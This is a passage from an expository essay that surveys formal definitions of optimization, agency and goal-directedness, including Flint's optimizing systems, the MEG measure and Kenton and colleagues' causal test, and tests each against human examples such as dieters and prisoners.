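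Filan concedes that the cap does not refute Yudkowsky's full account, because the cap is more simply described as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimizer. That reply does not work for Filan's second example, a liver, which is too complicated for a short mechanical description. Without a liver, Filan would die and stop earning money, so the definition implies that Filan's liver is optimizing Filan's bank balance.

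One reader suggested treating things like the bottle cap and the liver as the products of optimizers. Filan replied that the reader's definition would also make the earth's crust the product of something optimizing for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no Holiday Inns without the crust. Another reader proposed that an optimizer differs from an ordinary bottle cap in how many circumstances it can achieve its outcome. An ordinary cap stays on the bottle in far fewer circumstances than a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on whatever anyone tried. Filan preferred a definition based on a system's internal algorithm, partly because people want to identify an optimizer before they run it, but later wrote that nobody seemed to have developed such a definition.

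Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the opposite mistake, in which the definition wrongly excludes a person. Filan is playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to Filan, the Go master Shin Jinseo is ready to take over if Filan plays very badly or vanishes. Filan's side would be more likely to win without Filan, so under the definition, Filan is not optimizing for a win. If Shin would win 99% of the time, a win by Filan scores only −log₂(0.99), or about 0.01 bits, relative to the baseline in which Filan is absent.

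A commenter replied that a player who wanted only for their side to win ought to let Shin play, so perhaps Filan's real goal is to win unaided. This is unconvincing because Filan does not know Shin is there. The same commenter gave a better example of how these definitions fail when an agent is ignorant. Alice has spent her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her every kind of evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. She is very good at destroying paintings, so defining her goal by the outcome would give the opposite of what she wants.

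### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by how reliably a system reaches a result, rather than by how unlikely the result was. An optimizing system tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the *basin of attraction*, to a smaller set, the *target configuration set*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Flint's simplest example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still reaches the same answer.

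Flint's human example is a building crew in a closed chamber with food, power, materials, a blueprint and good reasons to follow it. The target set contains every arrangement of the chamber's contents in which a house matching the blueprint stands. The basin contains the arrangements of healthy workers and usable materials from which the crew would build that house. If an intruder took down some walls at night, the crew would put them back in the morning. The basin excludes arrangements in which the intruder has destroyed the materials or killed the crew, because nothing would then get built.

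*Robustness* measures how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A review posted under the essay argues that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance only puts the system into a different state, and if that state is in the basin, the system will still go to the target. Flint is therefore describing an attractor, a standard notion in the mathematics of systems that change over time. Flint acknowledges that the two ideas are very close.

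Optimization is a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

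This approach handles luck well. If someone spins the dials while the thief is at work, a thief who knows the code will dial it again, but one who was about to succeed by a lucky guess will probably fail. Filan also thinks that Flint's definition classifies the Go player correctly, at least against a weaker opponent.

Flint excludes the bottle cap because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The cap keeps water in, but water that gets out does not return. A similar argument could exclude people who protect things. A museum guard can stop a vase from being broken but cannot restore a broken one, so if the target is an intact vase, the guard is excluded too. The guard qualifies if the target is an intact vase with nobody about to knock it over, because the guard brings this about from many starting points, including one in which a child is running towards the plinth. But an observer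 has to choose that target, and would probably choose it because guards obviously have goals.

Flint responds to the liver example by arguing that asking which part of the system does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, so the question is badly posed. The person, the liver and the economy together form an optimizing system that moves towards a high bank balance. *Duality* is the degree to which a system can be separated into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, whereas a tree has no such parts. Strictly, then, Flint's definition classifies the building site as an optimizing system but does not classify the builders themselves.

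### Changing one's mind, and growing old

Suppose the people in the chamber are a couple building for themselves. They start on a house in March, decide in June that they would prefer a workshop, and have one by September. If a letter from outside changed their minds, it was a disturbance that gave the system a new target. But if they simply thought it over, the system was already heading toward a workshop in March, and Flint's definition gives no grounds for including a house in the target set, even though the couple wanted one then. Yudkowsky's measure has a related difficulty, because the workshop may score highly on their June ranking and poorly on their March one, and the formula does not determine which ranking to use.

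Ageing is a harder test, which Flint does not discuss. A living person of any age, in almost any state of health, will be dead within about 120 years, even if their diet changes, they move to another country or one of their illnesses is cured. Hardly any building project reaches its end state as reliably, so the definition, read literally, seems to make death a target of every human life.

Flint could reply that death is not a target, because a target set must be small compared with the basin, and a body's atoms can form a corpse or dust in far more ways than they can form a living person. Flint uses this argument to deny that the universe is optimizing for disorder. A commenter on *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), which makes some of Flint's ideas precise, says there are "too many ways to be dead" for death to be a target.

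The reply works for death but not for narrower effects of ageing. Most people's hair turns grey if they live long enough. Grey is only one possible hair colour, and the result is robust, because dyed hair grows back grey at the roots. Yet someone who dyes their hair every month is plainly not aiming at grey.

Flint also considers judging systems only up to some time T, since everything decays eventually. If T is one year, the crew finishes its house and a healthy 40-year-old does not count as heading for death. But if a woman's goal is to grow an avenue of oaks for her great-grandchildren, any period long enough for the trees to reach full size also includes her death.

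### Redirecting a system

A better way to distinguish the house from the grey hair is by how easily one could change the result. Flint calls this *retargetability*, meaning that a tiny physical change would produce an equally robust system with a different target. A different blueprint would get the crew to build a different house, but no comparably small change would make a person's hair turn red with age. Flint says a tree would grow leaves of another shape only if one changed the genes in all its cells, and hair is presumably similar.

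*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines the idea formally for a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. A pattern of cells p is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if placing p in any context in C eventually leads to a state with property P. It is retargetable for a set of goals G if there is some C such that, for every property P in G, a small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for P within C. A pattern is more retargetable when G contains more goals and the changes needed are smaller. The post leaves open how to measure the size of a change.

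Retargetability helps answer objections to Flint's definition that are based on everyday examples. Bread in an unattended toaster ends up toasted or burnt wherever one puts it, and a fallen leaf rots almost anywhere. A starving person grows thin whatever their starting weight, despite trying desperately not to. All three examples meet the definition, or come close. Turning a toaster's dial can change the result from pale toast to dark, but no small change would make the toaster boil an egg, so its G is tiny. People can take up a vast range of goals, often after hearing a single sentence.

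However, Flint's definition does not require retargetability, though he does measure it. A ball in a valley has almost none and still meets the definition. Requiring it would cause problems for human cases, because the Game of Life post suggests that it may be hard for a system to be both robust and retargetable. A crew that builds whatever the drawing shows is easy to retarget, but it will also follow a forged drawing. A mother looking for her lost child will get past almost any obstacle, and nobody could talk her into looking for something else. Some small change to her brain might redirect her, but nobody knows what it would be, so requiring retargetability could exclude one of the clearest cases of a person pursuing a goal.

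The review under Flint's essay proposes adding learning instead. On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer worries that risks from optimization would otherwise include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions from those for AI risk. Learning fits the human cases better than retargetability does. Unlike a toaster, the mother can learn, and she finds out where her child went by asking people.

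It might also help with Alice. The commenter who invented her suggests judging her across all the worlds she could be in, given what she has seen. In most worlds where someone has that much evidence that a button creates paintings, it does create them, so the definition would identify her goal correctly. But it is hard to decide how probable each world is. If observers use one set of probabilities for everyone, people who start from different assumptions will look foolish. If they use Alice's own probabilities, they have to extract them from her mind, and the definition no longer depends on outcomes alone.

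## Agents defined by how well a goal predicts their behaviour

Judging Alice by outcomes alone gave the opposite of her actual goal. Dennett's intentional stance suggests asking instead whether a supposed goal helps predict what she does. The lectern example showed that a goal can predict behaviour perfectly and still add nothing, so a formal version of the stance needs to compare the goal's predictions with predictions made without it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares them with predictions from mechanical rules, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares them with chance.

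### Goals against mechanical rules

A *device* description lists how a system responds to each input. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do what serves that goal. A thermostat is a borderline case because it has a short description of each kind ("if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting"). A neural network that plays Go well is clearly an agent, because its device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its agent description is just the goal of winning at Go.

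An observer does not know beforehand which goal or which rule to try, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. Let M_g be the probability that the goal-based descriptions, averaged together, give to the actions the observer saw, and let M_d be the same for the device descriptions. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal. An agent usually takes a best step towards its balloon but errs at some unknown rate. A device's move depends on its previous move and whatever is directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had probability e^−11.3 under the agent descriptions and e^−18.2 under the device descriptions, so the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent.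 It was also classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it followed walls or ran in circles, it was classified as a device.

A woman jogging round a track would also be classified as a device, since the odds that the triangle running in circles was a device were more than 200 million to 1. Her goal is to get fit, but none of the balloons represents it. This false exclusion comes from the list of goals, not from Bayes' rule, and an observer can correct it only by thinking of the right goal. The method also has no third category. After 100 random moves, the triangle had a 92% probability of being a device, although neither kind of description predicted its moves well. The verdict "device" may therefore mean only that no goal on the list fits.

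The definition already includes one change prompted by human behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had observed that people often switch goals partway through what they are doing, as the couple did when they started a house and finished a workshop. Orseau and colleagues drew on this and let the agent change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. They tested the change on a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the agent's goal was fixed, the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device, because the path was a very inefficient way to reach any single balloon. The odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent when it could switch goals.

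Each switch between goals makes the agent description less probable. With four goals, a switch at step 50 makes it about 200 times less probable (51 × 4). The repair therefore works for people who occasionally change their minds, but not for a shopper who changes direction at every aisle.

The answer also depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues intend. An observer might consider every possible computer program as a device description and give shorter programs more weight. One of those programs can work out what any given agent would do, so a device description never has to be much longer than the corresponding agent description. Like Dennett's Martian, this observer can do without the intentional stance. Penalising programs that take a long time to run makes agents distinguishable from devices again. But if the time agent descriptions spend on planning isn't penalised, nearly everything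 may look like an agent, and Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. People do seem to be agents for any observer with realistic limits, but that result still depends on someone choosing the limits.

### Goals against chance

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Entropy here is a measure of how random a policy is. They illustrate MEG with a mouse that may or may not be after cheese, but the same arithmetic applies to a woman who decides each day whether to keep to her diet. The calculation has four steps:

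1. Choose a decision and a candidate utility function. Here the decision is to keep the diet or break it, and the utility is +1 if she stays within her calorie limit that day and −1 if she does not.
2. For each average utility that she could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. An average of 0.6, for example, requires keeping the diet with probability 0.8. The resulting family of policies covers every level of skill, and it assumes nothing about her except the goal and how well she does at it.
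3. Find the policy in this family that best predicts her actual choices. The measure of success is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what she did.
4. Subtract the score that a coin toss would get.

In symbols, for one decision with n options,

MEG = max over π′ of E[log π′(action | situation) − log(1/n)],

where π′ ranges over the family from step 2. With several decisions, one adds up the gains. Each π′ gives an action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0, this is a coin toss. As β grows, the policy picks the best action more and more reliably, and when β is negative it favours the worst.

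Suppose the dieter keeps to her diet on 80% of days. The best predictor assigns a probability of 80% to her doing so each day, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

| Days on which she keeps the diet | MEG | MEG with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
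| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 |

MEG measures how much evidence a person's behaviour gives that she has a goal. Someone who sticks to her diet four days in five gets a daily score of only 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, but over 30 days the evidence adds up to about 5.8 nats. This makes a typical month about 320 times more probable under the goal than under a coin toss.

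The fourth row is a false inclusion. A woman who breaks her diet on 80% of days gets the same score for the goal of keeping it as one who keeps it on 80% of days, because a policy with a negative β predicts her behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and say it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that someone's performance is an accident. As a correction, they suggest multiplying the score by −1 if the average utility is worse than random choice would achieve. The last column of the table applies this correction.

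The sign corrects the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle what she wants. If she simply prefers dessert, −0.19 is right. But she may sincerely want to keep the diet and still give in most evenings, in which case the corrected measure counts her weakness as evidence against her having that goal. Her choices are the same in both cases, and a later section explains why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality.

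The woman who keeps her diet half the time scores 0, as if she had no relevant goal, but a more detailed model might raise her score. Suppose she always keeps the diet when she eats alone and always breaks it when she eats with friends. Her score rises to 0.69 if the model includes company and the utility function depends on it, rewarding restraint when she is alone and dessert when she is with friends. Adding company to the model without changing the utility function would not raise her score, because a utility function that rewards only dieting predicts the same behaviour in both situations. MacDermott and colleagues allow utility functions of this kind, and give the similar example of a system that follows instructions, whose goal-directedness shows up fully only if the utility function can depend on the instruction.

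This fix changes the goal from the one the observer started with to dieting when alone and enjoying herself in company. That may describe her accurately, but it also makes a fit too easy to find, because given enough context, such as the date, some utility function will fit any fixed record of kept and broken days. If the dieter is torn and nothing predicts what she will choose, her score stays at 0 even if she agonises every evening. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show that it is absent, so a score of 0 wrongly excludes her only if one reads it as "no goal" instead of "no evidence of this goal".

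Behaviour also gives little evidence of a goal that is easy to achieve. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the scores of optimal policies on a small grid with a cliff. When one square counted as the goal, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. When three squares counted, it scored 16.8, because more policies would have done well. Similarly, a passenger's behaviour gives little evidence that she wants a seat if the carriage is empty, since almost anything she does gets her one. If the observer doesn't know the goal and tries many utility functions, the score stays high, because some other utility function may predict the behaviour better than the true one. The optimal policy on the grid went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better. By the same reasoning, a passenger who takes the first seat she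 reaches would seem to want that particular seat.

### The prisoner who cannot leave

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is always 0 for a goal that a system cannot influence. If every policy leads to the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is to act completely at random, so the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance. A prisoner who longs to leave but cannot affect whether she gets out therefore has a MEG of 0 for the goal of leaving.

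This is correct if the question is whether her behaviour is directed at leaving, because she reads, eats and sleeps, and none of that is an attempt to escape. But if the question is whether she has the goal of leaving, it is a false exclusion. This error matters for safety. A guard who concluded from her score that she was content to stay would be mistaken, and so would a developer who drew the same conclusion about a securely contained AI system.

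MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring goal-directedness under interventions might fix this, but they leave that to future work. Here, it would mean unlocking the door and seeing what she does. A prediction could not easily replace that test. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what an observer can infer about an agent's behaviour in a new setting, even if the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the old setting.

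In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The observer wants to know which one it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to different choices for these new patients. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a choice, and it is generally harder to meet if the new circumstances were rare in the old data. A record of how a prisoner behaves in a locked cell is therefore poor evidence of what she would do if the door were open. We expect her to walk out because we know how other people behave.

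A second prisoner tries the door every morning because she thinks the guards may have forgotten to lock it. The lock is electronic and they never forget, so her action has no effect in a correct causal model, and she also scores 0. This is a clearer false exclusion, because she is trying to leave. Her behaviour makes sense only in a model of the prison as she believes it to be.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a definition that allows for such mistakes. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.) They ask whether an observer can interpret a system's internal states as beliefs that change correctly with new information, and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs and some goal, rather than whether a goal improves prediction. The beliefs must be consistent but can be false, so the second prisoner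 could qualify. However, the definition requires exact updating by Bayes' rule and optimal action, which real people rarely manage, so as a general definition of agency it would exclude nearly everyone. Biehl and Virgo do not claim that all agents are rational in this way, and regard their definition as one example among several possible ones.

### Which goal, and whose?

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's several objections to MEG also concerns goals that are out of reach. They imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so wandering about looks the same as the best possible pursuit of cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They acknowledge the proof that such an agent scores 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest score possible there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

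The reply shows that MEG should not be read as the share of possible effort that an agent makes. It does not show that the definition is too permissive, because a score of 0 means that the goal has no predictive value. Rajcic and Søgaard offer another case, in which the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, and say that the result depends on how one formalises "affecting" the utility. But MacDermott and colleagues' argument relies only on every policy yielding the same expected utility, so the mouse scores 0 here too. The real difficulty with unreachable goals is that the measure can miss goals people have, as in the prisoner's case.

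Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later? The same questions arise for the dieter, who may want to weigh less, to fit into a particular dress by June, or to stop her doctor from nagging. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a therapist who explains to a client that she is really searching for recognition. They use the example against methods that look for goals inside a system, but it also shows that people may not know the best description of their own goals.

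A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes this problem precise. If a decision affects a distant goal only through an intermediate variable, MEG for the intermediate variable is at least as high as MEG for the distant goal. If dieting affects the woman's weight only through the calories she eats, she will seem at least as intent on eating fewer calories as on losing weight, so MEG cannot distinguish her means from her end. An observer could sometimes distinguish them by changing the circumstances, for instance by cancelling the party she bought the dress for and seeing whether she keeps dieting. But there are always further descriptions of her goal that no available test would separate. This is a strong objection to claims to have found *the* goal, but a much weaker one to the claim that she is pursuing some goal in this area.

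Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the method breaks down when several agents respond to one another. They put two mice in a grid, where each can see what the other decides while making its own decision. The causal diagram then contains a loop, so the usual calculations no longer apply. Two people trying to pass each other in a corridor are in a similar position.

Dividing the episode into moments often removes the loop, because each person then responds to what the other did a moment earlier. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the second mouse still needs to know how the first one decides. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. In the corridor, an observer can avoid this problem by treating the other person's habits as part of the surroundings. That would not work for two poker players, who keep adjusting to each other. Methods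 from game theory can represent such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The objection therefore applies to bargaining, rivalry and deceit, but not to most episodes in which a person acts alone.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any result describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. They accept that such measures may still be useful if people state their assumptions. Dennett's reply about the Martians supports a less sweeping conclusion. Observers choose the variables and the candidate goals, but how well a goal then predicts what the dieter does is a fact about her behaviour. Two observers who disagree about her score can check whether they made different choices. A later section treats these choices as parts of a *reference frame*.

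### Goals and beliefs that fit anything

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) studies the case where an observer places no limits on goals or beliefs, which shows how much depends on these choices. The observer knows a system's complete policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it never receives. The observer may attribute to the system any beliefs about its surroundings and any goal of making some event happen at least once, provided the policy is optimal given those beliefs and that goal.

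Every system has at least one such attribution. If the system "believes" that success is certain whatever it does, for example, all policies are optimal. A stricter condition requires beliefs and a goal for which the system's policy is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that meet this condition are exactly the deterministic ones, whose behaviour involves no chance. Any deterministic system meets it if we attribute to the system the belief that deviating from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. A rock that stays put, for example, would "believe" this about the slightest movement. A system whose behaviour involves chance cannot meet the condition, because its policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, each policy in it must be optimal too.

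This condition would fail as a definition of agency. It includes the rock, and it excludes the woman who keeps her diet with probability 0.8, assuming her lapses are truly random and do not depend on something the observer has left out.

People with limited memories complicate the result. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, discuss an example based on the absent-minded driver, a puzzle in decision theory. In a simple version, a man must take the second exit to get home, but the exits look alike and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he turns off with probability q at each exit, he gets home with probability (1 − q) × q. Always turning and never turning both fail, and his best policy is to toss a coin at each exit. A random policy can therefore be the only optimal one for a driver with no memory. A definition that ignored the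 limits of human memory could wrongly conclude that he has no goal.

McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say it poses a challenge for tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*. It does not refute that test, which gets its results by allowing only four goals. MacDermott and colleagues have a similar safeguard. They acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the utility function can reward the system's own actions directly, so they recommend measuring goals about other variables. These tests therefore exclude the rock by considering only goals that an observer finds sensible. McGregor and colleagues say their framework cannot yet identify which attributions are more natural or useful, and suspect that the answer involves limited rationality.

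Their work also shows how an observer can misjudge an agent's beliefs. Suppose a woman wants her brother to hear some news. She has left him a note with the news, asking him to come to Paris, and she is 90% sure that he has read it and gone. She can make one phone call, either to his home or to his hotel in Paris. She should call his home, because the call makes a difference only if he never saw the note. An observer who inferred her beliefs from this choice might conclude that she thinks he is at home. McGregor and colleagues prove that one can always describe an optimal system as updating its beliefs in this way, as if it had not yet succeeded. They also prove that there is another permissible description with ordinary updating, so her behaviour does not determine which description is true of her.

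*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result about systems that keep something within bounds, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as inputs arrive, though the beliefs may be trivial. The result also covers organisms that regulate themselves, so a sleeping man whose body keeps its temperature steady can be interpreted as having beliefs about the bedroom. Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer imposes both these beliefs and the bounds that count as good. The sleeper is therefore not a problem for the theorem, but taking the theorem to show what he believes would be a false inclusion.

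### Separating effort from ability

Prediction-based scores also mix up how hard someone tries with how well they can do. Two women may each keep their diet on 80% of days, one because she gives in on the fifth day and the other because her workplace canteen serves nothing suitable that day. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the use a system makes of the capabilities it has:

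GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with those capabilities − random performance).

The first woman could keep the diet every day, and choosing at random would keep it on half of them, so her score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The second can keep it on at most 80% of days, and choosing at random would keep it on 40%, so her score is (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 1. This matches the ordinary judgement that the second woman is doing everything she can. The score is negative when someone does worse than random choice, so a woman who could keep her diet every day but breaks it on 80% of days scores −0.6.

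The score depends on what counts as a capability. If willpower counts, a woman who gives in every evening despite her best efforts may be fully goal-directed, but if it doesn't, she scores as barely trying. The formula can't give a score until this is settled. The score is also undefined for the powerless prisoner, because her actual, random and best possible performance are all the same and the formula becomes 0/0. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could in theory deal with their examples of unreachable goals. An undefined score is less misleading than a 0, which someone might read as "does not want to leave", but it still doesn't show what she wants.

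Everitt and colleagues applied the definition to language models that had to stack virtual blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after estimating the heights of all the blocks from noisy measurements. They also tested each model on the parts of the task separately to find out what it could do. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, did not make full use of their abilities, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little.

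Psychologists test people's persistence in similar ways. In one test, people try to make words out of sets of letters, some of which can't form a word, and the psychologist records how long they keep trying. Someone who gives up early may be saving energy for something else. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues point out that models may have learned in training to keep their answers short. A low score therefore means that a person or model is not fully committed to the assigned task, but it doesn't show what other goals they may have.

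Mistaken beliefs can also make an agent look less committed to its goal than it is, as they did for the prisoner who tries the locked door. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests for this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which had to find its way to a goal square on grids with walls. A separate network learned to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model seemed to place itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may therefore have come from mistaken beliefs about the grid.

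This evidence has limits. The reconstructed map predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did, and preliminary attempts to change the moves by altering the model's activity worked only when the researchers intervened on all its layers at once. The map may therefore differ from whatever the model was acting on. With people, an observer can at least ask the prisoner why she tries the door, though people's reports of their own reasons may be unreliable.

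## Agents defined by adapting when consequences change

If we unlocked the prisoner's door and told her, we would see whether she wants to leave. Kenton and colleagues base their definition on experiments of this kind. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Psychologists use almost the same test to distinguish purposeful actions from habits, so much evidence exists on how people perform.

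### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

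0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese therefore goes right.

A mouse that always turns right, whatever happens, would do the same. The difference shows only if someone changes the ice or the cheese and gives the mouse a chance to find out:

| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
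|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese changes direction if the cheese moves to the left, or if the ice starts carrying the mouse the wrong way. If both happen, it goes right again. But if the chance of cheese on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.6, right is still the better choice, so a mouse that keeps going right may or may not want cheese.

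The formal model has ordinary variables and *mechanism variables*. The ordinary variables describe which way the mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese in a single run of the experiment. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slip probability, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. Lifting the mouse onto the left-hand square once is an intervention on an ordinary variable. Spreading grit on the ice for all future runs is an intervention on a mechanism. The mouse can learn about the grit from repeated runs, and the experimenter measures its policy only after it has finished learning.

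Most mechanisms do not depend on one another. For example, putting grit on the ice does not move the cheese. An agent's policy is an exception, because it depends on mechanisms that operate only after the agent has acted. An experimenter can find such dependencies by changing one variable and checking whether another responds while all the others are held fixed.

### Finding the decision and the goal

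Adapting is not enough to make something an agent. A rubber plug that swells in water will fill a wide pipe as well as a narrow one, so it adapts, unlike the rock in the earlier example. To rule out such cases, the method removes the effects of the adaptation and checks whether it still happens. Suppose the water can take another route, so that blocking the pipe doesn't change the flow. The plug still swells to fit, but a plumber who knows about the other route doesn't try to block the pipe. A variable counts as a *decision* only if it adapts while its effects matter and stops adapting when they don't.

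A similar test identifies the goal. If the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it stands, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, and its policy stops depending on it. This shows that the mouse's position was only a means. In the original set-up, the mouse's policy responds to where the cheese is, and getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so the method labels getting the cheese as the *utility*.

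This helps separate the dieter's means from her end, which the predictive measure could not do. If an experimenter convinced her that eating less no longer affected her weight and she stopped counting calories, calories were only a means. But what gets labeled as her goal still depends on which variables the model contains. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out the real utility, the method labels whatever leads to it as the utility instead. A model that included the dieter's calories but not her weight would make calories her goal.

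Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct decisions and utilities under five assumptions. One is that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation, which no person does. Another is, roughly, that only decisions respond to consequences in the way the method tests for, which rules out false inclusions of this kind. Without these assumptions, the method can still find people's decisions if the model includes something they care about enough and the experimenter can change which choice is best and let them know. However, it may then also label other things as decisions.

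The method also has trouble with cooperation. Kenton and colleagues discuss a human and a robot that share a utility, and find that the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. By the same reasoning, two parents who want only for their child to recover would count as one agent. The method also fails on a very common kind of human action, where someone's action affects only other people's utility, and they benefit because others know their policy. For example, a cook washes the salad every evening, although no diner can see whether she has done it tonight. Diners come because of her reputation. In a model of one evening, her washing affects their health but not her income, so the method would wrongly treat it as a chance event, if we ignore the effort it takes her.

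### Whether people pass

Kenton and colleagues claim that the method "reliably classifies humans as agents", but they qualify this by saying that people would "usually" adapt if "suitably informed" about the change. They add that people are easy to inform because one can tell them.

The claim holds for some of the people earlier definitions got wrong. The prisoner who tries the electronic lock every morning would stop if a guard convinced her that it never fails, and she would try another door if she heard it was open. Alice, who destroys paintings because she thinks her button creates them, would stop pressing it if she learned what it did, so the definition gives her the right goal.

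People who act on principle also adapt when consequences change, but to see this the observer has to think of the right variable to include in the model, as with the jogger whose goal was not among the balloons. Suppose a man returns a borrowed book because he promised to, and would do so whether the lender was grateful or rude. If the model includes only the lender's reaction, he never adapts. If it also includes whether he keeps his promise, the experimenter can change what keeping it requires, for instance by having the lender tell him to keep the book, and he then keeps the book.

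Habits are a harder test, because someone acting from habit may know that the consequences have changed and carry on anyway.

### The psychologists' version of the test

Psychologists first developed their test with rats, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then they let it eat pellets until it is full, or make it feel ill after eating them. When they return it to the lever, no pellets arrive, so the rat cannot learn anything new from pressing. Rats press less for food they no longer want after moderate training, but keep pressing after long training, which psychologists call a habit.

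This procedure, known as *outcome devaluation*, changes how much the animal wants the result. A *contingency* test instead changes what the action leads to, as the grit on the ice does. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of change, but it gives the system time to learn, which the psychologists' procedure deliberately prevents. A rat that kept pressing and kept getting pellets that made it sick would presumably stop eventually. It would pass Kenton and colleagues' test but fail the psychologists', because it didn't stop before experiencing the new result.

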